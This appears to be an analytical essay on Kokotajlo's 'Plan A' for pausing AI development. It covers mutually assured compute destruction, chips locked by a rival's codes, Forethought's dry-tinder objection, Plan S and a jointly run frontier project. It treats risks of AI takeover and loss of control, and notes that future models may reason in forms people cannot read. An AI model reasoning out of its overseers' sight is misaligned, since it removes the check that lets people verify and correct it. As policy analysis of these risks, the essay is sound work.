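Kokotajlo proposes two ways to make this possible, and would use both. Designers could make new chips stop working unless the rival country regularly sent them a code. Each country could also build its new data centres near its rival, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each country could seize the rival's sites near its border. Staff would presumably wreck the chips before the other side arrived, so neither side would have them. Kokotajlo thinks seizing these sites is much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside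 Washington.

Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a similar idea, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI. Under Plan A, though, countries would agree in advance to make their new data centres easy to destroy.

Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen.

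### The dry-tinder objection

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood near a fire. Under Plan A, software progress pauses in about 2030, but compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, increasing compute by a factor of *C* would make the explosion about 5^(log₁₀ *C*) times as fast.

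| When the agreement fails | Compute, compared with 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Time taken, if it would have been a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | About 600 | About 14 hours |

The exact figures depend heavily on the fivefold estimate. If compute matters less, as Gan's model assumes, an explosion in 2040 would be 100 times faster instead of 600, but it would still be over in less than four days.

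Unused software makes the problem worse. Companies would have to publish new algorithms, and an international body would ban those it judged too dangerous, but a cheat could start using all the banned ones at once. Inspectors would also have more potential cheats to watch, because more companies and countries would acquire enough compute and knowledge to attempt an intelligence explosion.

Forethought argues that this would make the pause unstable, because one secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. Anyone who feared a rival was about to try would be tempted to go first. If the agreement failed, the race could be more dangerous than if nobody had paused.

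How much this matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 was already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could hardly raise the risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A could create a danger that didn't exist before.

### Would a government really destroy the data centres?

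Plan A proposes destroying the dry tinder when the agreement fails. Forethought doubts that governments could do this fast enough. If they took several days to notice a breach, the explosion might already be over, or the cheat might have copied its model and algorithms elsewhere. The cheat could also disable the codes in advance, disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests barring each country's military from the area around its own sites, but that gets complicated with more than two powers. If China could reach some of Europe's data centres but the United States could not, the Americans would have to trust China to destroy them.

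Forethought worries most that governments could destroy a cheating country's data centres but would choose not to. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would, in this case, protect the country that cheated. If the United States broke the agreement, China would know that destroying American data centres meant losing its own. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and could expect to lose its own in return. By then, chip factories and robots might make up most of both economies.

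China would have another reason to hesitate. Forethought reports that under Plan A the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%. Each country would also keep some chips in protected storage, in proportion to what it had before the agreement, so the United States would have 80% of the stored chips and China 8%. Destroying all the chips outside storage would cut China's compute from more than half of the American total to a tenth.

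The threat would weaken over time as the economy came to depend more on AI. Suppose a government thinks that losing control of AI, or being conquered by a rival that has it, would be 20 times as bad as losing its data centres. It should destroy them if it thinks the chance of that disaster is above 5%. If its economy came to depend four times as heavily on AI, losing the data centres would be four times as bad, so the chance would have to be above 20%.

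Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge, and says it should be. If destroying data centres cost little, he argues, governments would threaten to do it over tariffs. When the cost is huge, they would respond to mildly alarming developments with ordinary diplomacy and destroy data centres only to prevent something worse than losing their own.

Kokotajlo also accepts that governments might lose their nerve. In his example, a new American president believes scientists have made superintelligence safe and lets companies go ahead. Other governments are unsure, but they don't want to wreck their economies over something they think will probably be fine. He points out that they would at least have had several extra years to study the problem, and that they would hold back only if they thought the risk fairly low. This defence is reasonable if governments can judge the risk. But his greatest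 worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake, and the power to destroy data centres would not help in that case.

### Should compute or software stand still?

Forethought suggests reversing Plan A by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a "very reasonable alternative" and says he would be very happy with a version of the plan that did it, but gives several reasons for preferring to let compute grow.

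One reason is that governments can destroy data centres but can't make people forget an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than larger versions of familiar ones, because the methods that keep current models under control may not work on them. Extra compute would also make it easier to use safer methods. Many models now write out their reasoning in words that people can check, but developers may later prefer models that reason in a more efficient form that nobody can read. If staying with readable reasoning took ten times the compute, a world that was still adding chips could supply it within a year or two.

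These are good reasons to expect that AI built under Plan A would be safer. Forethought leans towards improving software first, though it is unsure which approach is safer overall, and it has the better argument about whether the agreement would last. After a ban on new hardware, a country that wanted to race would have to build data centres before it could go much faster. Building an average American site takes about two years, and other countries could watch it happen. The best thing to withhold is whatever a country that cheated would need the most time to get, which at Yongbyon was new reactor fuel.

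Holding compute steady would also make it easier to change course, because governments could allow more chips later. If they let compute grow and then found they couldn't verify or destroy it quickly, they would have to persuade owners to scrap very valuable equipment.

A ban on new hardware has its own weakness, because new algorithms may leak to secret projects. Forethought suggests improving security and favoring algorithms that work only at a very large scale. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of Plan A, a contributor who had worked on the scenario also prefers strict limits on compute and thinks they could gain 15–30 years in many cases.

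### Plan S, a longer shutdown

The scenario also describes Plan S, which would shut down all AI development for much longer. Kokotajlo's main objection is that countries would eventually stop cooperating, and AI progress would then resume at full speed. Alexander cites the Iran deal and New START as precedents. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026.

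Hidden chips are another reason not to wait too long. If inspectors missed 1.5% of the world's compute and a secret project had all of it, the fivefold estimate implies that an intelligence explosion that would take a year with the full stock would take the project about 19 years. The AI Futures Project's own estimate for a secret project is somewhat more than a decade. Under Plan A, the open projects could speed up if they feared that a secret one was catching up, whereas under Plan S they would have stopped. Better chips and algorithms would also gradually make dangerous training possible on equipment too small to track.

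However, if Plan S stopped the growth of compute as well as training, it would leave much less compute to fuel a faster race later. If the plan then collapsed, the world would return to roughly the same race as before. Plan A is better if AI systems can make enough progress on safety during the pause to justify the danger of a faster race later. Nobody has good evidence on that, and the authors are not certain. One of them wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A", and Kokotajlo says he might switch to it if it proved politically easier and more stable.

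### Giving a rival the key

The codes in Plan A could also make a simpler halt more believable. If AI chips needed a rival's code to train models, their owner could keep them in warm standby and restart within hours of the rival's consent. To restart without that consent, the owner would have to break the lock on the chips or find others.

A halt that let owners keep running finished models for customers would need a lock that affected only training. One possibility is to remove the high-speed links between large groups of chips and give them to the rival. A small group can run a finished model, but pretraining a frontier model takes many groups working together. Removing the links would hinder reinforcement learning less, because most of its computing is inference. The owner might also have secret spares. But holding the parts abroad would still be better than storing them nearby, as at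 Yongbyon.

Designers would have to decide how long each code should last. If a code lasted 30 days, a cheat could carry on for up to 30 days after its rival stopped sending new codes. By Forethought's figures, that is twice as long as an intelligence explosion would take in 2033. If a code lasted an hour, an ordinary network failure could shut down services that millions of people depended on.

The codes would also give each government a new way to threaten the other. Withholding a code is easier than destroying a data centre and easier to reverse, so a government might try it during a trade dispute. The threat of retaliation would be a poor deterrent if the other side's hospitals and banks depended more heavily on AI. A government could also keep blocking training long after it was safe to resume, simply because its own AI was behind.

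A neutral country could reduce this problem by holding the parts and promising to return them a fixed time after either side asked. In the earlier example, governments needed two months to discover a secret restart and four to make sanctions effective. Requests to the neutral country would be public, so governments would need only the four months' notice. If the other side wanted to restart too, it could ask for its own parts the next day and lose almost no time. However, the neutral country would have to resist threats from two much stronger countries, and notice would not help if either side had hidden spares.

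Third countries that host data centres are unlikely to be passive. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places rather than sovereign states with their own interests. He also argues that making data centres vulnerable doesn't necessarily create stability. Kokotajlo expects some countries to volunteer, because they would gain influence over AI and might own some of the data centres. But a host could destroy the data centres on its territory, so the two main powers would have to trust it as well as each other.

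Someone also has to decide when to release the codes or parts. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A describes the threat of destruction in detail but has no real decision procedures. Without them, getting permission to restart could take years, as it did at Palisades.

Forethought suggests that, as explosions became faster, governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detected a breach, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but even a small error rate would be dangerous. If each of 200 data centres had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of being bombed by mistake, there would be an 86% chance of at least one mistaken bombing within ten years, and the victim might retaliate before anyone could explain the mistake. Automatically stopping the codes would be safer, because people could reverse it the next day.

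The restart times in this table are rough and assume that the staff are still there.

| Who controls the restart | Restart time if the rival agrees | Restart time if cheating | Main new danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival sends codes to the chips | Hours to days | Unknown if the lock can be broken, or about 2 years to rebuild with other chips | Blackmail, or an accidental shutdown |
| The rival can seize the data centres in a third country | Hours to days | Hours to days, but the chips may not survive | Fighting over the sites, or interference by the host |
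| The rival holds parts needed for training | Weeks to months | However long replacements take, or weeks with hidden spares | Refusal to return the parts |
| A neutral country returns parts after four months' notice | 4 months, then weeks to refit them | However long replacements take, or weeks with hidden spares | Pressure on the neutral country |

### One project with several owners

Governments could also run a single frontier project together, as CERN's member states run the LHC. Staff from every member country would work on the same training runs, so it would be hard for any member to start one there in secret. If the members halted the project, each could ask its own staff whether training had stopped.

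A member of the joint project could still leave and start again at home. It would have staff who knew the latest methods, and perhaps a stolen copy of the model, since a 15-terabyte checkpoint fits on a single large storage drive. It would therefore start at the frontier, while a country that had been running its own, less advanced project would have to catch up first. Its restart time would depend mainly on how much compute it could get elsewhere.

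The members could limit that temptation by putting nearly all their large stocks of AI chips into the project. A country that left would then need about two years to build a big data centre, and longer if the others controlled the supply of chips. But the host country could seize the project. Dividing the chips among several countries would reduce what any one of them could take, though it would also slow very large training runs.

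The members would also need a rule for halting training. If training required everyone's consent, any member could stop it and demand something in return for letting it resume. If a majority could order training, a worried minority might have no way to stop a dangerous run except sabotage. The members could compromise by letting any one of them stop training for two months, but requiring a majority vote to extend the halt.

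People with inside access could also misjudge what they see. Kokotajlo worries that a small group of auditors could mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. The joint project's staff would also have a reason to favour continuing it, because their careers would depend on it. Kokotajlo also opposes giving a few people control of the most capable AI, which is one reason Plan A has several companies in different countries, with their research open to the public. A joint project would concentrate that control, and countries outside it would have nobody inside to tell them whether a halt was real.
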